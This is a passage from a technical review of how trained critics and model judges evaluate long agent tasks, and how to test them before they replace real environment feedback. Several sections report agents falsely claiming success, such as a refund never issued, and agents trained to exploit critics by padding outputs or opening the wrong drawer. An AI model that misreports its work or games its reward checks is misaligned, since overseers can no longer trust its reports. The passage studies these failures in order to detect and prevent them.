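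Light and colleagues compare their method with reinforcement learning from text feedback, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2026. One version trains a model to act as it would with the feedback in its prompt, even when the feedback is absent. Another adds predicting the feedback to ordinary training on rewards. Both also train the model's actions directly and, according to Light and colleagues, use an outside teacher and a verdict on correctness. A higher score after such training could come from the rewards, the teacher's knowledge or the text, so isolating the text's effect requires a control that is trained the same way without the text.

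### Signals in training and in use

The next table sets out what each model learned from and whether it still needed a verdict on success afterwards.

| Trained model | Signal in training | Verdict at use | Are better critiques separated from extra attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic of Yao and colleagues | change in score after the critique | yes | partly: the untrained critic had equal retries |
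| Critic of Xie and colleagues | tests on the revised program | no | partly: no control with verdicts alone |
| Reflection model of Valiente and Pilly | outcomes before and after the reflection | yes | no |
| Success predictor of Valiente and Pilly | outcome of the whole episode | no, but it needed earlier verdicts on the same task to do well | no |
| Acting model of Bensal and colleagues | success of the second try | only for the second try | no: no blind retry |
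| Acting model of Dong and colleagues | successful recoveries, then task success | no | single attempt, but extra training data |
| Acting model of Light and colleagues | its own explanations | no | single attempt, but no mismatched explanations |

The acting models in the last three rows don't need a verdict on a first attempt because the training has changed how they act. That doesn't enable them to judge a finished attempt, which a replacement for the environment would have to do. Of the critics that write advice, only the one trained by Xie and colleagues had to determine without being told whether anything was wrong. The explaining critics could easily be tested the same way by giving them a mixture of successful and failed attempts, removing the sentence that reports a failure, and counting how many successes they tell the agent to change.

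## Why long interactive tasks are harder to judge than single answers or code

Xie and colleagues trained their critic to find faults without a verdict, but they did so on programming problems, where the task and the whole program fit in the critic's prompt. A critic judging a long task on a website or desktop has less of the information it needs. The record shows what the agent observed and did, but success depends on the state of the environment, which the record shows only in part.

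### What a critic has to know

| | What the critic can read | How it can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | the question and the whole answer | rereading | facts it does not know |
| Code | the task and the whole program | running the program repeatedly | behaviour on untested inputs |
| Sequential task | the instruction, actions and observations | looking again, if the environment still allows it | the true state, responses to untried actions, delayed effects |

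A critic can see all of a chat answer, and nothing that happens later changes the text. With code, the critic also has to predict what the program will do, but it can often check these predictions easily by running the program, because each run can begin from the same starting point.

In a sequential task, the critic has to reconstruct a situation that kept changing. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same action on a website can have different consequences depending on the login, the session's history and changes made by other services. On a desktop, a late step may depend on a change to a file that is no longer visible on screen. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) notes that the usual check examines only the final state, whereas a critic judging individual steps must follow everything that led to it, sometimes across hundreds of steps. For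 each step, the critic has to work out which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible at the time, and whether the step brought the agent closer to it.

### A form that may not have been saved

Suppose an agent changes a delivery address on a shop's website and clicks "Save". The form closes and the page shows the new address. The shop's server may have stored it, but the agent's record would be identical if the login had expired, the server had refused the change, and the page were showing a copy held by the browser.

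A critic that reads only this record has no basis for giving different verdicts. If 80% of such clicks save the address, its best policy is always to answer "saved", which is right 80% of the time. Longer reasoning can help the critic notice that it doesn't know whether the address was saved and advise the agent to reload the page, but only the reloaded page can show whether the server has the new address.

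In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge model, given only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, because its input was the same. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs, so its reasoning was good enough once it had the relevant steps.

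Judges can also fail when the evidence is in the record. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, where an agent reports completing a task but the environment's state contradicts this. One airline agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it. False success made up 45% of failures in simulated airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks. The share was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. This suggests that a second observer discourages false reports, although telecom was the only domain where the customer could check.

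Advani then asked five models to tell false successes from real ones. The score was the chance that the judge ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would give 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.576 with the full record, 0.632 when it also had the exact task specification, and 0.640 when, instead of adding the specification, Advani removed the agent's closing message. The history of tool calls could have exposed many of the false reports, but the judges gave too much weight to confident wording. Reasoning didn't reliably prevent agents from making false reports either. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate, falsely reporting success in 79% of its failures, and its reasoning often explained why an action should have worked without checking that it had.

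A simple classifier based on word counts did much better than the judges. When each method could flag 10% of attempts, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the classifier had been trained on attempts whose outcomes were known from environment feedback, and it had learned the signs of failure in a particular domain. It did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

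### Blaming the right step

A critic that correctly detects a failure still has to find its cause. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) gives a precise definition for computer-use agents, which operate software through screenshots, clicks and typing. An action is correct if it raises the probability of final success:

P(success | situation after the action) > P(success | situation before it).

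An incorrect action makes success less likely but does not always rule it out, so a successful attempt can contain mistakes that the agent recovered from. A failed attempt can also contain good actions.

The record doesn't contain these probabilities. To estimate them, a developer could return the environment to each situation many times and let the agent finish the task from there. With 25 runs from each situation, the standard error can be as high as 10 percentage points for each estimate and about 14 for the difference between two neighbouring situations. A 50-step attempt has 51 situations, counting the start and the end, so this would take 1,275 runs and still miss many moderate mistakes. The estimates also depend on which agent finishes the task, since a more capable one recovers from more mistakes.

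Some mistakes have no visible effect until much later. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 115-step recording in two graphics programs. The instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows a pentagon. The later recolouring and export go as requested, so the attempt looks successful unless the judge compares the shape with the instruction. A critic that looks for the first error message, or the first action with no effect, will find nothing wrong.

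An early mistake can also make a critic blame many later steps. If an agent picks the wrong product, adding it to the basket and choosing delivery also fail to serve the customer, although the agent may have done both properly. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, therefore score later steps separately from the earlier error. They also give one score for how well the agent worked and another for whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page with no password available can do well on the first score and fail the second, and advice to search differently would not help it.

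### Actions that cannot be undone

When a critic wrongly rejects a correct program, a developer can undo most of the damage by restoring the earlier version. But if an agent orders a book, the confirmation page fails to load, and the critic wrongly reports that the order failed, the agent may order a second copy. A critic can prevent a harmful purchase or message only by objecting before the agent acts, when there is no outcome to inspect.

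Critics can miss unrequested side effects even when they review a finished attempt. In one AgentHorizon test, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a 195-step attempt that had published text nobody asked for. The attempt met the main goal, so a judge had to look for changes beyond those in the instruction to catch the problem.

Irreversible actions also make critics harder to train. The methods in the previous section compare several retries from the same starting state, but a live website may have changed after the first attempt, and the agent cannot unsend an email. A simulator avoids this problem by restoring the starting state, provided it reproduces the relevant behaviour of the real system.

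*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps a judge to inspect the environment instead of only reading the record of an agent's run. Shi and colleagues replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state of a database, file system or office document, then let the judge inspect it with tools. For research questions, the judge could search the web. Across the benchmark's three areas, judges with tools scored 0.13 higher on F1 than judges that only read the record, but their average was still only 0.72. To keep the tests repeatable, Shi and colleagues left out tasks with unstable screens and questions about fast-changing facts such as prices, where an old record is least reliable and a judge most needs to check again.

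### How errors accumulate

Suppose a critic reviews every step and wrongly objects to 5% of good ones. If its errors are independent, a faultless attempt of 50 steps passes without an objection with probability

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08.

The median AgentHorizon recording has 121 steps, and a faultless attempt of that length has a 0.2% probability of passing. The critic could object to only about 0.2% of good steps if 90% of faultless 50-step attempts were to pass.

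False objections make it harder to find the cause of a real failure. Suppose a 50-step attempt contains one bad step, and the critic catches 90% of bad steps but also objects to 5% of good ones. On average, it raises 0.9 correct objections and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 false ones, so only about 27% of its objections point to the actual mistake. If the agent stores every objection as a lesson, most of those lessons will be wrong.

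A critic's errors are rarely independent in practice. A critic that misreads the layout of a website will probably misread it at every step. Suppose it objects to 1% of good steps on familiar websites, which make up four fifths of the attempts, and to 21% on unfamiliar ones. The average is still 5%, but 48% of faultless 50-step attempts pass, compared with 8% if the errors were independent. Almost no faultless attempt on an unfamiliar website passes. If the critic objected either to every step of an attempt or to none, with the same 5% average, 95% would pass.

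Correlation therefore means that fewer attempts receive a false objection, but it makes second opinions less useful. If three critics each accept a given failure 20% of the time, independently, a majority accepts it 10.4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web-agent judges that found strong dependence between their verdicts, even among attempts with the same outcome and similar length. Two of the judges used the same underlying model.

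Asking one judge repeatedly can reduce accuracy. If the judge is right 40% of the time about a certain kind of attempt, the majority verdict of three independent calls is right only 35% of the time.

Judging the whole attempt at once avoids multiplying the error rates of single steps, but the judge has to find the relevant evidence in a long record. The same analysis reports that three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of attempts and 18% to 48% among the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that length alone may not explain the drop, because longer attempts often involve harder tasks and some had reached the step limit.

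### Why acceptance means less on hard tasks

Even if a critic's error rates stay fixed, the meaning of its verdict changes with the difficulty of the tasks. As in the revision formula, let p be the share of attempts that succeed, a the rate of false rejection and b the rate of false acceptance. The share of accepted attempts that are correct, called precision, is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b].

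If a critic wrongly rejects 10% of successful attempts and wrongly accepts 10% of failed ones (a = b = 0.1), its precision, the share of accepted attempts that are correct, is 90% when half of all attempts succeed. When only a tenth succeed, the critic accepts nine successes and nine failures out of every hundred attempts, and precision falls to 50%. Retrying doesn't fix this if attempts are independent and the agent stops at the first one the critic accepts, because that attempt has a 50% chance of being correct no matter how many came before it.

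On easy tasks, the critic's rejections are unreliable instead, as the revision formula showed. A developer therefore can't assume that a critic's precision on one set of tasks will hold on another, or after the agent has improved.

Rosset and colleagues measured both error rates for three judges of web agents, and the last column below shows the formula's result for each judge. In each cell, the first figure comes from 140 attempts labelled by in-house experts and the second from 106 attempts labelled by outside annotators.

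| Judge and model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Precision if a tenth of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% | 16%, 14% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% | 38%, 25% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% | 25%, 20% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% | 41%, 23% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% | 88%, 49% |

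With a newer model, the older judges accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier accepted a smaller share of failures with the same model. It writes separate criteria for the task, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. Its 88% figure could easily change, because a 1% rate in such a small sample amounts to about one attempt. Its 8% false acceptance rate on the other set is also low, but at that rate half of the accepted attempts on hard tasks would be failures.

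### Measured accuracy on agent attempts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of such judges, using 1,302 attempts by web agents that experts had labeled. The most precise of its 12 judges, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and accepted 83.1% of the successes. Its precision was 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, but 63.0% on the harder WorkArena++, where agents succeeded less than a fifth of the time. The low success rate probably accounts for part of that gap, though the two sets differ in other ways.

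Some of these judges accepted an agent's account over the evidence. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge described it as purchased.

AgentHorizon tests newer judges on longer tasks. Annotators recorded themselves carrying out pairs of similar instructions, and the researchers created failures by swapping them. Each failure therefore shows competent work on a slightly different request. The table gives results on the 528 hardest items. A judge with tools could choose which screenshots to open, while a direct judge received the whole record at once.

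| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, direct | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, direct | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 but lowered the average for Qwen, which rejected many more successful attempts when it had to choose what to inspect. At GPT-5.5's error rates, precision would be about 44% on tasks where a tenth of attempts succeed. These items are hard because Lù and colleagues selected those that three other models often misjudged. On the remaining 683 items, GPT-5.5 with tools averaged 92.6%. The benchmark's recordings also contain no confident but false claims by an agent, which are a common source of error.

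Other results are much better. *CUA-Universe* (2026) covers 16 applications. Human annotators agreed with its judge on 475 of the 480 attempts it accepted, and the other five were partial successes. Of 480 attempts it rejected, 25 had fully succeeded. The best judge in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reached 90.9% accuracy on phone tasks, though no single method was best with every model. In CUARewardBench, whose attempts have fewer than 25 steps, a system that required unanimous votes reached 89.8% precision on whole attempts and 81.7% on single steps. Model judges can be accurate in some environments, particularly when failures are easy to see, but accuracy in one environment is a poor predictor of accuracy in another.

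The human labels are uncertain too. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly always from success to failure. Some had probably missed a real error, but the verifier's confidence may have swayed others. The researchers also reviewed 30 attempts labeled successful in AgentRewardBench and judged eight to be failures under their own, stricter guidelines.

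### When the environment's verdict is wrong

The environment's own success signal can also be wrong, just as a critic can. That signal usually comes from a short program that checks an answer, a file or a database record, and the program may check for the wrong thing. Dong and colleagues audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the attempts, the check had rejected a valid result, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken, such as one that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery. The error rate ranged from none of 24 attempts on WorkArena to more than a fifth on two other benchmarks. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it gives no estimate of how often the checks accept bad work.

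Rigid rules cause many of these false rejections. In AgentRewardBench, the official checks passed only 55.9% of the successful attempts. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a desktop check that rejected a file called "Mount Huashan.jpg" because the name was not on its list. In that paper's audit, two annotators each found at least 35 false rejections and no false acceptances. Automatically generated checks are not clearly better. Those in *SCALECUA* (2026) agreed with experts on 82.5% of 160 attempts.

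DecompGym shows the opposite error, in which an output check accepts attempts that should be rejected. Its judge read the code and rejected 108 attempts for breaking the rules on how to solve the problem. Output checks alone would have accepted 93 of them. In the paper-cutting example, the rejected program and the accepted one that followed it returned identical outputs, so no output test could distinguish them.

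A paper mill that only wants a good cutting plan could use either program, but a user who relies on the word "optimal" needs the proof. Claude Sonnet 5 made 92 of the 96 unproven claims of optimality. In eight other rejected attempts, the required procedure never ran or could not affect the result, and in four a different method produced the solution. Cheng and colleagues read the judge's reasons for every rejection but did not review the accepted programs by hand, so the judge's false acceptance rate is unknown.

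## Testing a trained critic before it replaces the environment

Critics and environment checks both make mistakes, so a developer has to judge how much damage a critic's mistakes could do in a given role. Critics commonly fill four roles, each relying less on the environment than the one before.

| Use of the critic | What the environment still checks | Cost of a wrong verdict or bad advice |
|---|---|---|
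| Advice after a real failure | the failure and the retry | a wasted attempt |
| Ranking attempts before a real check | the attempts ranked highest | wasted checks and missed successes |
| Deciding when to stop | nothing further on that task | a failure delivered as a success |
| Only reward in training | nothing during training | an agent that learns to fail in ways the critic accepts |

A critic can be useful for choosing which attempts to check but unsafe as a replacement for the check. Suppose a tenth of an agent's attempts succeed, and its critic accepts 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 90 successes and 45 failures. If the developer runs a real check on only those 135 attempts, two-thirds of the checks find a success, compared with a tenth without the critic. If the critic replaces the real check, a third of the attempts it approves are failures.

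A critic that only gives advice needs to be compared with blind retry and with the raw error message. The tests below are for the other three roles. Ranking requires the first two tests, stopping the first three, and training all four.

### First test: both error rates, on new tasks and a newer agent

The developer collects successful and failed attempts at tasks the critic did not see in training, removes any mention of the outcome, and counts the critic's false acceptances and false rejections separately.

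If the true false acceptance rate is 5% or more, the chance that the critic accepts none of n independent failures is at most 0.95ⁿ. This bound first falls below 5% at n = 59, so a critic that accepts none of 59 real failures has a false acceptance rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Allowing one false acceptance raises the number of failures needed for the same claim to 93. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 failures with none accepted.

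The sample size has to be fixed in advance, because adding cases after a bad result weakens the claim. A larger sample also makes the test less likely to reject a good critic. A critic whose true rate of accepting failures is 1% has a 45% chance of accepting at least one in a sample of 59.

The failures used to test the critic should come from different tasks, since the developer learns little more from ten failures caused by misreading the same website than from one. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time needs about 590 attempts to produce 59 failures. A critic that rejects everything would pass a test made up only of failures, so the developer also needs a similar number of successes to measure how often the critic wrongly rejects them.

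Someone should read the cases where the critic and the environment disagree. Hu (2026), in *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, audited 74 failure reports from a tool-use benchmark and found problems with the benchmark in all of them. Only 35 also contained a supported fault by the agent. Hu selected the reports from failures, so the audit doesn't show how common such problems are overall.

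These error rates apply only to the agent that produced the attempts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic verifiers, describes a verifier whose rate of accepting wrong answers rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers got stronger, although the verifier had not changed. The same verifier rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. *Variation in Verification* (2025) likewise found that GPT-4o, used as a fixed verifier, helped weak and medium models most. The developer should therefore repeat the test with each new agent and report hard and easy tasks separately.

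### Second test: a cheaper alternative

A trained critic should at least beat a rule that always gives the same verdict, which the success predictor in MUSE apparently did not do. The critic should also beat a simple classifier trained on the same outcomes.

Another cheap alternative uses two versions of the agent's own model. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a model after reinforcement learning, π*, with the version before it, π_ref. They score an action a in situation s by

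A(s, a) = β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)],

where β is a positive constant. If reinforcement learning raised an action's probability from 20% to 60%, the score is β log 3. For an ideally trained model, they prove that this equals the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the model's average action in that situation. They report that choosing among eight attempts with this score worked better than choosing with specially trained critics. They also picked the best way of combining the word scores for each task, which may flatter the method. It requires the probabilities from both versions, which developers of closed models rarely release.

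A critic used for ranking should be tested with as many candidates as it will rank in use. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) searched for good sequences of actions on WebShop by keeping the options that a critic scored highest at each step. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a critic trained to judge whole attempts, the score fell from 19.5 to 8.0 when the search widened from two options to eight. The same model scored 30.5 without search after ordinary training on demonstrations. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 51.0 to 57.0 when the search widened.

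Xi and colleagues' own critic is a process reward model, which scores each step instead of the whole attempt. It learns to predict the chance of success after each step and how much the step changed that chance. The change matters because a useful action, such as leaving a page to log in, can look like a detour. With this critic, the smaller model's score rose from 30.5 to 62.5 as the search widened. Training still uses the real outcome of each attempt, but it estimates the value of earlier steps by working backwards from that outcome instead of rerunning the task from every step.

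### Third test: the loop without the environment's verdict

Next, the developer runs the whole loop with the critic deciding when to stop. The environment records whether each attempt succeeded, but neither the agent nor the critic sees the result. The agent still receives its ordinary observations. Two other conditions start from the same first attempts. One uses the environment's result to decide when to stop, and the other keeps the first attempt as final. For example, if 40% of first attempts succeed, and the success rate rises to 70% with the environment's results and to 55% with the critic, then the critic has recovered half of the gain.

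The number of attempts has to match the intended use, because each wrong attempt is another chance for a false acceptance. With a 5% false acceptance rate and 20 independent wrong attempts, the chance that the critic accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If a critic wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of five failures is 23%. An agent that cannot do a task will therefore often end with an accepted failure if it is allowed to keep trying. When the failed attempts are similar to one another, this chance is lower on average across tasks, but the critic may accept nearly all the failures on some tasks.

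### Why a critic that passes can still fail in training

Picking the attempt that a critic scores highest can help even when the critic is imperfect. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated a critic whose scores had a correlation of ρ with true quality. Using this critic to choose the best of N attempts achieved a fraction ρ of the gain from a perfect verifier. At ρ = 0.5, it still achieved half the gain with 4,096 attempts. However, the simulated critic's errors were random, and the attempts came from a fixed source.

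During training, each wrong attempt that the critic accepts makes similar attempts more likely, so the 5% measured beforehand may soon no longer apply. The amount of harm depends on whether the agent can reproduce the error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% without the flips. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained a trigger word, and accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

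In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested predicting which error a model will exploit first by multiplying how often the model produces a certain kind of wrong answer by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose training uses 256 attempts per step. An error that the agent makes once in 10,000 attempts and the critic accepts 90% of the time earns a reward about once in 43 steps. An error that the agent makes once in 100 attempts and the critic accepts only 20% of the time earns a reward about every second step, so it will probably spread first.

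In 12 training runs that ended in exploitation, the error with the highest product was always the first to spread, while the error that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. Lyu and colleagues also compared two related judges. The one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one of three.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO scores each attempt against its group, so a false acceptance scores about +2.6 if it is the only rewarded attempt among eight, but about +0.4 if seven of the eight are rewarded. These experiments used maths problems and a small model that the researchers had first taught to produce the suspicious answers. Without that teaching, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

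### Fourth test: a trial run with real checks

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a critic on 10,000 attempts at interactive ALFWorld tasks, then trained a 3-billion-parameter agent to get high scores from it. After 400 training steps, the agent's real success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the critic's score kept rising. Choudhury also trained several critics on different parts of the data, hoping their disagreement would expose the problem, but all their scores rose.

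Similar failures have appeared with language models as judges. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of agents in simulated environments, an agent trained on a verifier's reward learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the judge model to accept wrong results. The paper reports that adding a style check stopped this. In *VAGEN* (2025), an agent crossing a simulated frozen lake learned to predict that the player would be at the gift's position, because the judge rewarded that sentence in many different situations.

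A rising success rate doesn't rule out exploitation of the critic. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a critic that judged camera images. The critic ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer.

| Change after training | Right drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
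|---|---|---|
| Critic as reward | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's true outcome as reward | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

On a physical robot, policies trained with the critic opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% for policies trained on the true outcome. Most failures in the original test were instead cases where the robot made little progress. These were easy to judge and raised the critic's overall accuracy.

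Luo and colleagues offer a check that needs no training run. The developer sorts the untrained agent's attempts by type of outcome and compares each type's average score with that of the attempts it could replace. A type of failure that scores higher than those attempts will tend to become more common during training. On a second task, cube stacking, they used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would have this problem. Training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise them in the other two.

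Testing a critic in advance can also show whether it tends to score too high or too low. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why an access rule had allowed or blocked a request. A program can compute the exact quality of each explanation. One flawed verifier checked only whether the listed reasons were sufficient and didn't penalize irrelevant ones. Before training, it ranked the worse of two explanations higher 21% of the time and usually scored explanations too high. After the models were trained on its scores, the verifier's score reached 0.940, but true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667 because the models padded their lists. Training on the exact score instead raised quality to 0.871. The damage recurred in replications, but its size varied.

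For an agent, the developer can combine these checks with a short trial run. At fixed intervals, the environment scores a random sample of attempts, and the developer counts each type of failure. The developer stops training if the critic's scores keep rising while real success stalls, or if one type of failure becomes more common. If the environment scores 100 attempts at each of two intervals, a 12-point drop like Choudhury's is about two standard errors. Using the same tasks both times makes the comparison more precise.

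Retraining the critic on the agent's latest attempts can restore progress. Over three rounds, the score of Choudhury's agent rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%. This still requires a lot of real feedback. His description of the set-up gives 10,000 attempts per round, while a later comparison with the same scores gives 70,000. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the benefit of repeated retraining shrinks over time. For agents that operate software through a screen, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) lists retraining and unanimous votes as ways to reduce false acceptance, but describes robustness under long training as an open problem.

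The critic was more reliable as a ranker. When it chose among 16 proposed actions at every step, the first-round agent's success rate rose from 73.9% to 84.3%, and the final agent's rose from 88.1% to 91.0%. The final agent's gain is only about four tasks, but it required no extra attempts in the environment.

### Simulators and forecasts as partial substitutes

A learned simulator replaces a different part of the environment than a critic does. Developers train it on recorded situations, actions and the observations that followed, and the agent then rehearses with its predictions. Choudhury discusses this as a way to reduce slow interactions with the environment. Training the simulator still requires real recordings, but the agent can then rehearse some steps instead of taking them in the real environment.

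Small errors accumulate in long simulated runs, as they do when a critic judges every step. An agent trained in a simulator can also learn actions that work only because of the simulator's errors. No simulator can predict where a lamp is in an unfamiliar room, so simulators are most useful for modeling rules that stay the same between tasks. WorldEvolver, the system described in *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026), therefore keeps correcting its forecasts against real observations.

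Xie, Xu and Jiang's system, the Improvement Dynamics Model, predicts whether a change to an agent's program will help. It extends *Hyperagents* (2026), in which one part of a program solves tasks and another part rewrites both. Before each real test, a language model reads the proposed change and the results of earlier changes. For each task, it estimates the chances that the changed agent will solve the task, fail the tests, not finish or submit nothing. If the predicted total is below the current agent's real score, the rewriting part receives the forecast and may revise the change once.

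In one case, an edit broke the program by putting instructions outside a text string. The forecast gave an 88% chance that the agent would not finish any given task, and the revision fixed the edit. A syntax check would also have caught this error, but other forecasts concern effects that no syntax check can detect.

The changed agent then takes the real test whatever the forecast, so forecasts do not replace any real evaluations. On a coding benchmark, each of 40 changed agents attempted ten tasks, and those that solved at least four went on to the full set of 60. Typically, 5% of the agents reached the full set without forecasts and 45% with them. If the full set adds 50 tasks, a run takes roughly 500 real task attempts without forecasts and 1,300 with them.

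Forecasts may reduce the number of rounds of modification needed. The best score so far, averaged over the 40 rounds, had a median of 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 without. On 166 new tasks, the agents selected in runs with forecasts improved on the starting agent by 13.25 percentage points, compared with 5.42 in runs without them. A full run with forecasts used about 3.4 times as many tokens as one without, and at equal token budgets the advantage in average best score shrank from 46% to 10.9%.

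An extra revision without a forecast accounts for much of this gain. When the rewriting part revised every change once in this way, the median was about 0.262, more than half of the way from 0.210 to 0.306. The remaining difference of 0.044 has a wide 95% interval, from −0.065 to 0.093, because each method had only five runs. The forecasts may help, but this experiment can't establish that they do better than an extra revision.

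### Spending a limited number of real checks

The first real checks should go to a test set that is never used to train the critic and has enough failures for the calculation above. Others should go to random samples taken during use or training. The samples have to be random because choosing suspicious cases would give a misleading success rate.

The remaining checks can go to attempts that the critic has accepted. In the earlier example, checking all 135 accepted attempts exposes the 45 false acceptances, whereas 135 random checks would find about six. Attempts with high scores, new kinds of behaviour or unsupported claims of success deserve priority. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of models that graded their own answers. Obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

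Occasional real rewards may be too few to protect training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, training no longer stalled when a correct checker was used every tenth step, but it was still delayed. Preventing collapse required using the checker every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. If fewer checks are available, they are better used to decide when to stop training and which errors the critic must learn to reject.

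Training the critic on those errors reduces its mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. One group retrained a judge on strings it had wrongly accepted, which cut the average number of false acceptances in later training from 655 to 42. A new search then found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### When real feedback is slow, dangerous or absent

When outcomes arrive late, as in laboratory work, a critic can rank which experiments to run first. The developer should record the critic's predictions and compare them with the results when they come in. Until then, a high score from the critic is a reason to run an experiment but should not count as a result.

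If an action could cause harm, it is safer to let the critic block it than authorise it, because a wrong rejection usually wastes time, while a wrong approval may do irreversible damage. The critic is also likely to have the least training data for such actions, since developers can't repeat them. A person or a fixed rule can approve payments, deletions and messages instead, while the agent practises other actions in a simulator.

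Sometimes no success signal is available, but experts can demonstrate the task. Choudhury trained a second kind of critic to distinguish 10,000 expert demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour. An agent trained on this critic's scores reached 86.6% on ALFWorld after two rounds, compared with 63.4% for one that only imitated the demonstrations. The agent learned without outcome rewards, but it still acted in the environment and received observations, and Choudhury needed real outcomes to calculate both percentages.

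For work such as a research paper or a film review, the only reference may be human judgement. The 59-failure test then measures how often the critic accepts work that the human judges reject, so the result includes the judges' mistakes. Without these judgements, a developer can't estimate either error rate and has no basis for using the critic to approve work or as the only reward. A person can still use the critic's comments as suggestions of what to check.
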